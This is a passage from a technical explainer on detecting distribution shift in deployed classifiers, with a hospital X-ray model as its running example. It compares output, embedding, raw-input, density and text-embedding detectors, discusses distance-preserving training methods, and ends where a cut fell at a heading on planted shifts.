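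Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets. The bound was at least as high as the true error rate for 98.9 percent of the shifts with logits and for all of them with embeddings. ATC's estimate was at least as high as the true error rate for only 30 percent. However, the bound was less precise. It differed from the true error rate by an average of 15 percentage points with logits and 28 with embeddings, compared with about 7 for ATC's estimate.

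One comparison comes close to testing the blind spot, although none of the datasets is a shortcut benchmark like Waterbirds. Some of the networks were trained with domain-adversarial methods, which penalise a representation if another network can use it to distinguish source from target. For these networks, the bound from the logits was high enough for only 75 percent of the shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this weakness, because a representation that hides the shift also limits how much any critic can disagree. The bound from the embeddings still held every time, which suggests that the training had not hidden the shift completely, but it became invalid when they kept too few of the embedding's principal components.

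A critic can also fail because its training needs a smooth loss in place of the actual count of disagreements. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the losses in earlier work can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data, which makes Δ too small and the bound too low. The paper's replacement loss found a larger discrepancy in almost 80 percent of the cases tested. It can't help when Z has removed the shift, because then there is no disagreement to find.

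Ginsberg and colleagues avoid this limit with Detectron, which trains the new classifiers on the inputs themselves. These classifiers are of the same type as the monitored model and are trained to fit the original labelled data while disagreeing with the model on the new batch. For a batch of n inputs, each disagreement has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than classifying one more training example correctly. Detectron also trains classifiers to disagree with the model on a fresh sample of reference data, and raises an alarm if disagreement is significantly easier to achieve on the new batch. Ginsberg and colleagues assume that the model's predictions on new data can't be trusted if classifiers that perform equally well on the original data can be trained to disagree on the new data.

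In principle, this can expose a failed shortcut. Suppose a model relies on the marker, but the training data include some patients whose marker doesn't match their lungs. Ideal new classifiers would have to use the lungs to fit those patients' labels, so they would disagree with the model more often once the marker became less reliable. If the model had also used the lungs, they would agree with it and Detectron would not raise an alarm. But if the marker always matched the diagnosis in training, the new classifiers could use either the marker or the lungs, and Detectron could raise an alarm whether the model was right or wrong.

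Ginsberg and colleagues report that Detectron detects shifts better than earlier methods, especially in very small batches, some with only ten inputs. Marchant and colleagues show that Detectron's loss has the same flaw as Rosenfeld and Garg's, and that replacing it with their own loss increases Detectron's power. With either loss, the hospital has to train a new set of classifiers for every batch it checks.

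## What do independent and raw-input detectors miss?

A hospital can avoid its classifier's blind spot by testing the raw X-rays, or embeddings from a network trained for another purpose. The pixels contain everything the classifier could have used, so testing them avoids the information loss in the classifier's layers. But the bound on power applies to the best possible test, and the hospital doesn't know which test that is.

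### Raw inputs and the cost of dimensions

MMD can shrink as dimensions are added, and a smaller value is harder to tell from zero. Many people nevertheless believe that MMD works well in high dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) traces part of this belief to a confusion between estimating MMD and testing whether it is zero. The usual bound on the error of an MMD estimate doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but a test's power also depends on how large MMD is.

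For a fair comparison, they keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions constant while the number of dimensions d grows. Take two bell-shaped distributions with standard deviation σ in every direction, whose means are a distance ‖Δ‖ apart. Their divergence is ‖Δ‖²/2σ² in any number of dimensions. With a Gaussian kernel whose width follows the usual median rule, the squared MMD is roughly

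MMD² ≈ ‖Δ‖² / (σ² (d + 2) e)

where e is about 2.718. If the means are one standard deviation apart, this gives 0.031 in 10 dimensions and 0.000009 in 40,000, the number of pixels in a greyscale image of 200 by 200. In the simulations of Reddi and colleagues, power fell with dimension for every kernel width they tried.

The random error of the estimate shrinks as well, but only in proportion to 1/√d, so the number of images needed grows roughly with √d. Suppose the numbers are independent and only one of them shifts, by half a standard deviation. The table gives the approximate number of images per group that such a kernel test needs for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. The first row is for a simple comparison of means on the changed number alone.

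| Numbers tested together | Images per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63 |
| 100 | 320 |
| 10,000 | 2,900 |
| 40,000 | 5,700 |

The kernel test also becomes less general in high dimensions, where almost all pairs of images are about equally far apart. Over such a narrow range, a Gaussian kernel is nearly linear in the squared distance, and MMD with such a kernel measures only the distance between the two means. In the two-bit example, the shift changes the relation between the bits but not their means, so a kernel test would have very little power against it if those bits were two pixels among thousands. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) describes a similar limit for a distance-based test of whether two long vectors are independent. That test has only trivial power when the vectors' components are uncorrelated but nonlinearly related.

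A better test can help here, unlike with a lossy representation. Comparing the means of all 40,000 numbers one at a time, with the Bonferroni correction, would need only about 260 images per group to detect the shift in the table. The kernel test is better suited to a small change in every pixel, and would need about 15 images under the same assumptions if each pixel moved by a twentieth of a standard deviation. Reddi and colleagues point out that some earlier experiments shifted every coordinate this way, which makes the shift easier to detect with each added dimension and hides the loss of power.

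Neighbouring pixels in a real X-ray are correlated, so the image has far fewer effective dimensions than pixels. Overall brightness also varies from patient to patient, so a change in exposure would take more than 15 images to detect. A kernel test on pixels should still be most sensitive to changes in exposure or contrast across the whole image, and least sensitive to a small sign in one part of the lung.

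### Tests that learn where to look

Engineers can instead train a network to find the difference between the reference images and the new ones. They have to train it on part of each set and test it on the rest, because a network tested on its own training images would find differences that are due to chance.

For a domain classifier, the usual statistic is its accuracy at telling the two sets apart, where chance is 50 percent. No classifier can have an expected accuracy above (1 + TV)/2, which is 67.5 percent in the two-bit example, where the total variation distance TV is 0.35. If a classifier's true accuracy is a, then detecting that it beats chance, again with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, takes about

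m ≈ 0.77 / (a − 0.5)²

held-out images from each side. This is 25 for the ideal classifier in the example, 310 for an accuracy of 55 percent and about 1,900 for 52 percent. The larger cost is often in training. Koch and colleagues, for example, needed 30,000 photographs to train a classifier that could detect a batch containing only women.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, learn a kernel instead. The similarity of two images x and y is

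k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

where φ is a neural network, κ is a Gaussian kernel on its features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, and ε is a small positive number. The term with ε is a safeguard. Even if φ discards a feature completely, the true MMD is still zero only when the two input distributions are identical. In practice a feature that reaches the test only through this term may need a very large sample.

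Training maximises the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximises test power. Liu and colleagues also show that a domain classifier's accuracy test is equivalent to an MMD test with a crude kernel that depends only on which side of the decision boundary each image falls. The test therefore gives confident and uncertain classifications equal weight.

They compared real handwritten digits with digits from an image generator. The table gives the power of four tests at the 5 percent level.

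| Images from each source | Gaussian kernel, tuned width | Domain classifier, accuracy | Domain classifier, average score | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 600 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The deep kernel's advantage, which is largest when each example has many dimensions, was much smaller on particle-physics data with only four numbers per example. With 8,000 examples, the deep kernel had a power of 0.95 and the tuned Gaussian kernel 0.92.

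A harder comparison used CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs collected to match the CIFAR-10 test set as closely as possible. Existing classifiers are substantially less accurate on it, but its creators had found no significant difference between the two sets when they ran a domain-classifier test. Liu and colleagues trained their detectors on 1,000 images from each set and tested them on 1,031. The deep kernel detected the difference 74 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a test based on the domain classifier's accuracy and 32 percent for the tuned Gaussian kernel. A raw-input detector can therefore easily miss a shift that accompanies a loss of accuracy, even with two thousand images.

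These results are much better than those of Koch and colleagues, whose deep kernel did badly on retinal photographs. The differences between real and generated digits may be easier to learn. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the optimisation succeeds, their training method approaches the best kernel in its class as the data grow. The result doesn't guarantee a good kernel from a few hundred photographs.

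### Why a likely image can be unfamiliar

A density model learns to assign a probability density p(x) to every input. Flagging low-density inputs can miss unfamiliar ones, because the model may give them high densities. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that several kinds of density model trained on CIFAR-10's images of objects gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

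This can happen even when the density model is perfect. Suppose each training image consists of 1,000 independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Leaving out a constant, the log density of an image is −½ times the sum of its squared numbers, or about −500 for a typical training image. Flatter images, whose numbers have a standard deviation of only 0.5, have a log density of about −125. They therefore receive a far higher density than typical training images, even though they come from a different distribution. Nearly all samples from the training distribution still fall in the lower-density region because its volume is much larger.

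A density detector would catch the flat images if it flagged unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. A batch detector that ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the log densities would do this automatically. But a log density is a single number computed from the image, and very different images can have the same one. An image whose 1,000 numbers all equal 1 has a log density of exactly −500, like a typical training image, but its average is 1, whereas the average of a training image is rarely above 0.1.

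Li and colleagues use a similar example against typicality, which checks whether an input shares the usual properties of the training data instead of using its density. A point at the origin has a highly atypical length but a perfectly typical average, so someone has to decide which properties matter. They also describe training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the animals are dogs, and breeds are equally common within each species, a model of breed frequencies makes every dog look 100 times less likely than every cat, which is useless for finding animals that are neither.

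A detector needs the ratio of the density of unfamiliar inputs to the density of training inputs, but the training data supply only the second. Li and colleagues illustrate this with training inputs from a normal distribution centered at 0 and unfamiliar inputs from one centered at 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the training data peaks at 0, and its density separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.86. A terrible model that peaks far to the left assigns lower density to inputs farther right and reaches 0.92. If the unfamiliar inputs were centered at −2 instead, the terrible model would score 0.08.

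Their tests on images showed the same pattern. They trained normalizing flows, which compute an exact density through a chain of reversible steps, on photographs of faces. As the flows got better at modelling new faces, they first got better at flagging CIFAR-10 images and then got worse. Li and colleagues also fitted the density model behind the Mahalanobis distance, which has one bell-shaped cluster per class, to a ResNet-50's embeddings of ImageNet. As they deliberately made the model's covariance matrix less accurate, it got steadily better at flagging ImageNet-OOD.

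Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, did no better in principle. Li and colleagues used the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet as the score. The score worked fairly well on plants but failed badly on texture photographs. Although the model had never trained on the texture dataset, it could often restore noisy textures accurately, so its loss on them was low.

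Researchers disagree about the main cause of such failures. Zhang and colleagues attribute them mostly to errors in the fitted densities. Kirichenko and colleagues argued in 2020 that flows learn local relations between pixels rather than what an image shows. The bell-curve example shows that even a density without errors would not be the best score for every kind of unfamiliar input. In a hospital, a density model could react to noise or sharpness in an X-ray, while a change in the lungs barely affects the density.

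### Encoders that never saw the labels

An independent encoder also compresses its inputs, so it cannot keep the information needed for every task. The no-free-generalization theorem, which Federici and colleagues proved in 2020, states that if a representation z′ contains less information about the input than z does, there is always some label that z helps to predict and z′ does not.

The two-bit example contains such a label. Suppose an encoder keeps the marker S and drops the lung opacity C, and the label is 1 when the two bits disagree. In the training data they disagree in 5 percent of cases whether or not the marker is present, so S carries no information about the label, while the full image determines it. This label would also have revealed the failing shortcut.

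The theorem doesn't identify which labels a particular encoder will lose. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, give a condition for this. An encoder trained without class labels still has a training task, called a surrogate task, such as matching two altered copies of the same image. Their label-blindness theorem makes these assumptions:

1. The input x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂.
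2. The surrogate task depends only on x₁.
3. The representation z keeps everything needed for the surrogate task and, subject to that, as little else as possible.

Then I(x₂; z) = 0, so z contains no information about x₂ or about any label that depends only on x₂. The reason is the same as for domain feature collapse, with the surrogate task in place of the class labels. Choosing different classes for the training set doesn't help. Yang and colleagues prove that selecting images by a label based on x₂ can't create a connection between x₂ and x₁.

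Independence is a strong assumption. A person's identity and facial expression may come close to satisfying it, but pneumonia is related to age, posture and scanner type, so an encoder that represents those will contain some information about pneumonia. Yang and colleagues call it approximate label blindness when a little information remains. The third assumption is also strong, since real encoders don't compress so completely. As with domain feature collapse, the proof doesn't show how an encoder responds to a class it has never seen.

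This last objection is weaker for batch detection. If the new X-rays contain only familiar values of x₂ in new proportions, and x₁ keeps its distribution, an encoder that meets the assumptions produces exactly the same distribution of embeddings as before.

To measure the problem, Yang and colleagues designed the adjacent OOD benchmark. They randomly held out a quarter of a dataset's classes as unfamiliar and kept the rest as familiar, so the two groups differ in little except class. They made three such splits for each of three photograph datasets, which cover seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food. The table gives average AUROC values in percent.

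| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, maximum softmax probability | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR encoder, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Encoder trained to recognise rotations, Mahalanobis distance | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion model that fills in hidden patches | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN, maximum softmax probability | 58.7 | 76.5 | 80.5 |

The three detectors without labels were close to chance on faces and cars, and only SimCLR did noticeably better on food. But when SimCLR encoders trained on the faces, cars or food were tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, a nearest-neighbour score detected the unfamiliar images with an AUROC between 98 and 100 percent. Most benchmarks contain easy comparisons like these, which hide label blindness.

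CLIPN, a pretrained model that compares images with text, did well on cars and food. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the captions in its training data, many of which name a car's make and model. By contrast, captions with the word "angry" often accompany pictures without a face, such as an angry fist, which don't help with facial expressions.

The benchmark scores single images, but a batch test can combine weak evidence from many. Suppose a new class makes up 20 percent of a batch and the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Detecting the change in the average score would then take about 12,000 images per group if the score's AUROC is 55 percent, and about 700 if it is 70 percent. A test on the whole embedding might do better than either, but this isn't guaranteed.

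These results seem to contradict those of Roschewitz and colleagues, whose self-supervised encoders detected changes in patient sex that the classifier's outputs missed. But Roschewitz and colleagues changed features that the classifier had no reason to use, whereas Yang and colleagues changed the classes themselves, which a classifier learns to distinguish.

### How independent is an independent encoder?

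Suppose the hospital's classifier and an independent encoder each miss 30 percent of harmful shifts. A detector that uses both will miss only 9 percent if the misses are unrelated, but still 30 percent if both miss the same shifts.

In the extreme case, the detector's encoder is part of the monitored model. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) presents a case study in which a classifier of newsgroup posts and its monitoring system use the same embeddings, from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. Sharing embeddings is convenient, and it catches changes that the classifier's outputs would not show. But if the embedding model drops a feature relevant to a post's topic, neither the classifier nor the detector can use it. Hospitals that build both their classifier and their monitor on one large pretrained network would have the same problem.

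Separate networks can share weaknesses too, as the independently trained copies in Shah and colleagues' experiments did. An encoder trained to classify everyday photographs missed the same fall in the share of women as the X-ray classifier's own embedding, although the two had learned different tasks. SimCLR adds a blind spot by design, because its training rewards the encoder for ignoring the differences between altered copies of an image. In Yang and colleagues' version, the copies differed in colour, rotation and cropping. However, other networks often failed to recognise the synthetic images that Feather and colleagues had matched to one network, so at least some blind spots are specific to one network.

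Larger encoders help, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, from a ResNet-18 to ViT-G/14, the largest DINOv2 encoder. On ImageNet-OOD, a linear oracle trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images still had an error of more than 5 percent with ViT-G/14. As with the smaller networks, a nonlinear oracle might have reduced that error. Practical scores did worse. With the maximum softmax probability, FPR@95 (here the share of unfamiliar images accepted) fell from 83 percent for the ResNet-18 to 56 percent for ViT-G/14.

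Some of the apparent progress also comes from the pretraining data. Across 54 networks, Li and colleagues found a sudden rise in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger dataset that the ImageNet-OOD photographs come from. Accuracy on the familiar classes hardly changed. Pretraining had already exposed these networks to the supposedly unfamiliar objects. An encoder's score on a public benchmark may therefore poorly predict how it will handle a disease that appears after its training data were collected.

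### Text

Text has no obvious equivalent of pixels to test. A document is a string of characters or a list of token numbers (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes), and distances between those numbers are meaningless. Alibi Detect's *Text drift detection on IMDB movie reviews* therefore tests embeddings from a pretrained language model. It notes that this no longer strictly tests for a change in P(X), because the embeddings depend on the data and objective used to train the model. The hypothesis becomes P(φ(X)) = Q(φ(X)), where φ is the language model, so even a detector built for raw text has an encoder's blind spot.

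The tutorial truncates each review to its first 100 tokens, averages their BERT embeddings, compresses the result to 32 numbers with an untrained encoder, and runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number. With 1,000 reviews in each sample, the detector detected a change in the share of negative reviews from 50 percent to either 10 or 90 percent. The tutorial then replaced random tokens in copies of the reference reviews with a chosen word. Replacing five tokens per review triggered an alarm for all four words tested, but replacing one triggered an alarm only for "good" and "horrible", not for "fantastic" or "bad".

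The demonstration was small, with one run per word, and the alarm for "horrible" only just passed the threshold. But "fantastic" now appeared in all 1,000 reviews, which a simple word count would have revealed. The detector also could not have caught any change after the hundredth token.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked for the monitoring company Fiddler AI, compared six ways of turning text into vectors. Their detector clusters the reference embeddings, counts the share of new texts nearest each cluster's centre, and compares these shares with the reference shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They tested it on newsgroup posts with a changed mix of topics, online comments with a changed mix of groups mentioned, and food reviews from different years.

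The Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models responded well to the changes on all three datasets, though none was always the best. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, was consistently poor. BERT and TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are, did well on some datasets and badly on others. Sensitivity improved with embedding length up to about 256 dimensions, and with the number of clusters up to between 6 and 10.

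These comparisons mostly tested changes in topic, which general-purpose embeddings represent well. They provide little evidence about changes in negation, tone or the reliability of a claim. Clustering removes further information, because the ten cluster shares add up to one, leaving only nine independent numbers, and they don't reflect changes within a cluster. All six methods date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking may not apply to current embedding models.

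The approach has found a real fault on an online design platform, where the detector compared 1.3 million search queries, one day at a time, with a reference set of 500,000. In the fifth week the measured drift rose and stayed high, and most of the rise came from one cluster of queries that were gibberish or not in English. The cause was a change in how the platform processed such queries. Gupta and colleagues don't report whether the search results became worse.

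### Alarms over harmless changes

A more sensitive detector also responds to more harmless changes. The significance level doesn't prevent these alarms, because it limits only the alarms that occur when nothing has changed, and two months of X-rays never come from exactly the same distribution. With a million X-rays per group, a test on a single number per X-ray would have 80 percent power to detect a shift of 0.004 standard deviations, which is unlikely to matter.

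Suppose a hospital tests 50 weekly batches a year, of which ten contain a harmless change, such as a new image border, and one contains a harmful change. A raw-input detector that flags 95 percent of all changes and 5 percent of unchanged batches would raise about 12 alarms a year, and about one in 13 would be for the harmful change. An output test with the same false-alarm rate on unchanged batches that flags 10 percent of harmless changes and half of harmful ones would raise between three and four alarms, and about one in seven would be for the harmful change. Which is better depends on how much an investigation costs and how much damage a missed change could do.

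Li and colleagues point out that engineers deliberately design networks and alter training images so that predictions don't change when an object moves or an image becomes noisy. When such changes occur, a hospital usually wants the classifier to keep working without an alarm. A detector that is independent of the classifier has no information about which changes the classifier handles well. For example, the tests of Rabanser and colleagues detected the shift to new views of familiar objects even though accuracy had not fallen.

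A domain classifier can also miss a shift because it needs only one reliable difference to tell two datasets apart. If the hospital replaces a scanner in March, a classifier that compares later X-rays with last year's can separate them by the scanner alone. It will keep raising alarms every week, and its accuracy may hardly change when a more serious shift occurs in June. The hospital could update the reference set after each harmless change, but any harmful change it had failed to recognise would then become part of the reference.

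The table lists the typical strengths and weaknesses of each kind of detector. How strongly each applies depends on the data and the number of inputs.

| Detector works on | Detects best | Tends to miss | Harmless changes it may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored model's outputs | Changes in class frequencies and other changes that move the predictions | Changes in features the model ignores | A new mix of patients whom the model still classifies correctly |
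| Monitored model's embedding | Image alterations, including some that the last layer discards | Features that the hidden layers discard | Alterations that don't affect the predictions |
| Independent encoder's embedding | New scanners, changes in patient mix, images from another domain | Fine differences between classes, and features its own training discards | New scanners or patient groups that the model handles well |
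| Pixels, with a fixed kernel | Changes in exposure or contrast across the whole image | Small local signs, and changes only in how pixels vary together | New image processing |
| Pixels, with a domain classifier or learned kernel | Any difference that it has enough images to learn | Subtle differences in small batches | Any lasting difference, such as a replaced scanner |
| Log density from a density model | Changes in noise, sharpness or smoothness | Unfamiliar images with an ordinary density | Slightly noisier or smoother images |
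| Text embeddings | Changes of topic or language | Single words, and text beyond the length limit | New topics that the model handles well |

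## How far can the blind spot be narrowed?

Every practical detector misses something, so a hospital can't remove the blind spot. It can train its classifier to keep more information about each X-ray, or add a second detector without changing the classifier. It can also measure which shifts its detectors miss, and it can pay radiologists to label some of the new X-rays, which directly reveals the classifier's errors on them.

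### Training a model to preserve distances

Distance-preserving training tries to stop a network from giving different images the same embedding. Let h(x) be the embedding of image x, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between two images, usually the ordinary distance between their pixel values. The two-sided Lipschitz condition is that, for some constants 0 < L₁ < L₂ and every pair of images,

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′)

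The upper bound prevents a little noise from moving the embedding far. The lower bound rules out feature collapse. If it held for every pair, no two images would share an embedding, and the total variation distance between two distributions of images would be the same as between the corresponding distributions of embeddings. In the two-bit example, the model could still output only the marker S, but its embedding would also have to contain the opacity C. A test on the embedding could then detect the shift, but a test on the outputs would still miss it because the condition doesn't apply to the last layer.

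Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, pursue the condition with a gradient penalty. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces the softmax layer with a central point for each class. It computes a similarity K_c between an image's features and the centre of class c, and treats an image far from every centre as unfamiliar. During training, they add this term to the loss:

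λ (‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)²

Here ∇ₓ Σ K_c is the rate at which the sum of the similarities changes with each pixel, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term is zero when the gradient has length 1, so it discourages both too much and too little sensitivity. Penalizing only large gradients would not prevent collapse, because a network that gave every image the same embedding would have zero penalty.

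With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94.2 to 93.2 percent. It also made each pass through the training data take almost four times as long. With pictures of clothing as the familiar images and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar ones, a weak penalty raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, but the strongest penalty lowered it to 0.934.

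The penalty is a much weaker constraint than the two-sided condition. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the penalty constrains only the gradient of a single number. It doesn't require the network to respond to movement in any of the 3,071 directions perpendicular to that gradient. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that collapse still seems mathematically possible and call their explanation of the penalty's success speculative.

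Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, use residual connections and spectral normalization instead. A residual block adds its input to the result of its own computation g, so that it outputs x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most α, and α is below 1, the block can't shrink the distance between two inputs to less than 1 − α times its original size. To limit α, spectral normalization estimates the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the norm exceeds a limit c, it multiplies the matrix by c divided by the norm. For m residual blocks whose inputs and outputs have the same dimension, this gives

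L₁ = (1 − α)ᵐ and L₂ = (1 + α)ᵐ

The guarantee is weak for a deep network. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, L₁ is about 0.001 and L₂ about 58, so the network could weaken one feature relative to another by a factor of about 59,000. Real networks probably do much better than this worst case, but most classifiers also reduce the number of dimensions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Liu, Padhy and colleagues say that preserving distances strictly is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, and they choose c by its results on validation data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), an earlier paper on the same method, notes that an α below 1 is sufficient but not necessary for the two-sided condition, so a network with a looser limit may still satisfy it.

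Their method, SNGP, also replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training embeddings. This layer can't compensate for collapsed features, because a Gaussian process is just as confident about an unfamiliar image as about a familiar one if both have the same embedding (*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, 2021).

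Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) is simpler and does at least as well. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, 2021) train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. They then fit one Gaussian per class to the training embeddings and flag images whose embeddings fall in low-density regions. The table gives AUROC percentages for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

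| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| DUQ | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| Density, no spectral normalization | 96.1 | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| DDU | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Five networks, averaged | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

Spectral normalization added between 0.4 and 1.8 points to the density score and left accuracy at 96 percent. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that the residual connections matter more. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, however, spectral normalization raised the density score on TinyImageNet from 78.1 to 83.1, while the score on house numbers stayed at 87.5. DDU still did poorly on harder images. On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from outside ImageNet's classes, it reached 59.4 percent with a ResNet-50, against 50.7 for softmax entropy.

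DDU and DUQ are still available in current software. *probly* (2026), which describes a library of uncertainty methods, says that DDU's training makes the feature map "approximately" two-sided Lipschitz.

### Which differences should a model keep?

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tested how well scores from such methods separate a model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 0.782 for softmax entropy, 0.833 for SNGP, 0.773 for DUQ and 0.673 for DDU's density. On simulated street scenes with changing light and rain, where the model labels every pixel, softmax entropy scored 0.854 and DDU scored 0.467, which is worse than chance.

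This comparison is a little unfair to DDU, which uses density to find unfamiliar images and softmax entropy to find ambiguous ones, but it is relevant to a hospital that wants warnings about accuracy. Postels and colleagues attribute the poor results to the extra information in the embedding, much of which is unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. Like a detector on an independent encoder, a detector on a more sensitive embedding would probably raise more alarms over changes that the classifier handles well.

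They also found that stronger regularization didn't reliably give better results. On rotated handwritten digits, it clearly helped only with a method that trains the network to reconstruct its input, which doesn't require choosing a distance measure. They suspect that the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how different two images are.

An example supports this suspicion. In a greyscale X-ray of 200 by 200 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, a faint opacity that brightens a 10 by 10 patch by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 0.1 × √100 = 1. A change in exposure that brightens every pixel by 0.02 moves it 0.02 × √40,000 = 4. A network that preserved distances perfectly would represent the exposure change four times as strongly as the opacity, so MMD on its embeddings would have the same weakness as MMD on pixels.

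The deeper difficulty is deciding which differences matter. Van Amersfoort and colleagues imagine a label that depends only on the sign of one feature, x₁, while a second feature, x₂, also varies around zero in the training data. A new input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1,000. A doctor would want to know about this if x₂ is a medical measurement, but the model is right to ignore it if x₂ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so training for accuracy alone does not require the model to retain x₂ in either.

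A model can in principle keep x₂ in its embedding and ignore it in the last layer, so sensitivity does not have to reduce accuracy. DUQ lost a percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but DDU lost none. Liu, Padhy and colleagues warn that a very strict limit pushes each block towards copying its input, which leaves the network unable to learn much. The embedding would then be close to the raw image, so the hospital would gain little by testing it instead of the pixels.

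Distance-preserving methods can also be difficult to train. Neither Postels and colleagues nor Mukhoti and colleagues could get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports similar trouble with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and attributes it to the gradient penalty. Training succeeded only after a switch to spectral normalization and careful tuning.

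In *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2022) used layers that limit how far distances can grow to build a network for outlining brain tissue. Its uncertainty revealed tumours and other abnormalities better than that of earlier Bayesian networks. But tumours are new to a model trained on healthy brains, and most of the evidence for these methods likewise comes from unfamiliar or corrupted images. It bears only indirectly on a batch in which a familiar feature has become rarer. A hospital that bought its classifier may also be unable to retrain it to use these methods.

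### The cost of a second detector

Adding a detector doesn't require changing the classifier. The Duo test adds a self-supervised encoder to the output test to check batches, and domain filtering adds a detector for single images. Each added test makes the others less sensitive, because they all share the allowed rate of false alarms. A two-class pneumonia model has two output tests, one per class. Adding one embedding test makes three, so the Bonferroni correction sets the significance level of each at 0.05/3, or 1.67 percent.

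The output tests already ran at 2.5 percent each, so they lose little power. By the usual approximation for comparing averages, they need about 10 percent more X-rays to make up for it. If the hospital can't collect more, a shift that the output tests alone would have detected 80 percent of the time now triggers them 75 percent of the time.

Suppose the embedding test detects 75 percent of the shifts that don't show up in the outputs at all. By adding it, the hospital loses about 5 percentage points of power on the shifts that do show up and gains more than 70 on the others. Average power across the shifts that matter then increases if more than about 6 percent of them are in the outputs' blind spot. That threshold is lower if the embedding test also catches some shifts that show up in the outputs but that the output tests miss.

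For a two-class model, the hospital can avoid this loss by dropping one of the two output tests, since each repeats the other. It can then run the remaining output test and the embedding test at 2.5 percent each, which keeps the output test exactly as sensitive as before.

The number of images needed to detect a shift grows slowly with the number of tests. The table shows how many are needed for 80 percent power when only one of the tests can detect the shift, relative to running that test alone at the 5 percent level.

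| Number of tests | Level of each test | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.5 percent | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.67 percent | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.5 percent | 1.70 |
| 100 | 0.05 percent | 2.38 |

By comparison, a representation that weakens a feature twentyfold multiplies the number of images needed to detect a change in it by 400. Even ten tests are therefore worth running if one of them uses a representation that keeps the feature. However, a test that relies on 999 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.001, so it could never raise an alarm at the 0.0005 level.

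The hospital doesn't have to divide the false alarms equally. If it worries most about changes in the predictions, it could allow the output test a false alarm rate of 4 percent and the embedding test 1 percent. The output test would then need 7 percent more images than if it ran alone at 5 percent, and the embedding test would need 49 percent more.

A second detector adds little if it shares the first one's blind spot, as it may when both use the same pretrained network. It can also add little if it mostly reacts to harmless changes. Roschewitz and colleagues confirmed that Duo's alarm rate stayed near 5 percent on most of their datasets when there was no shift, but a new scanner that the classifier handles well would still set it off. The hospital could respond differently to the two alarms, for example by investigating immediately when the outputs shift and labelling a sample of X-rays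 when only the embedding does.

### Testing the monitor with planted shifts

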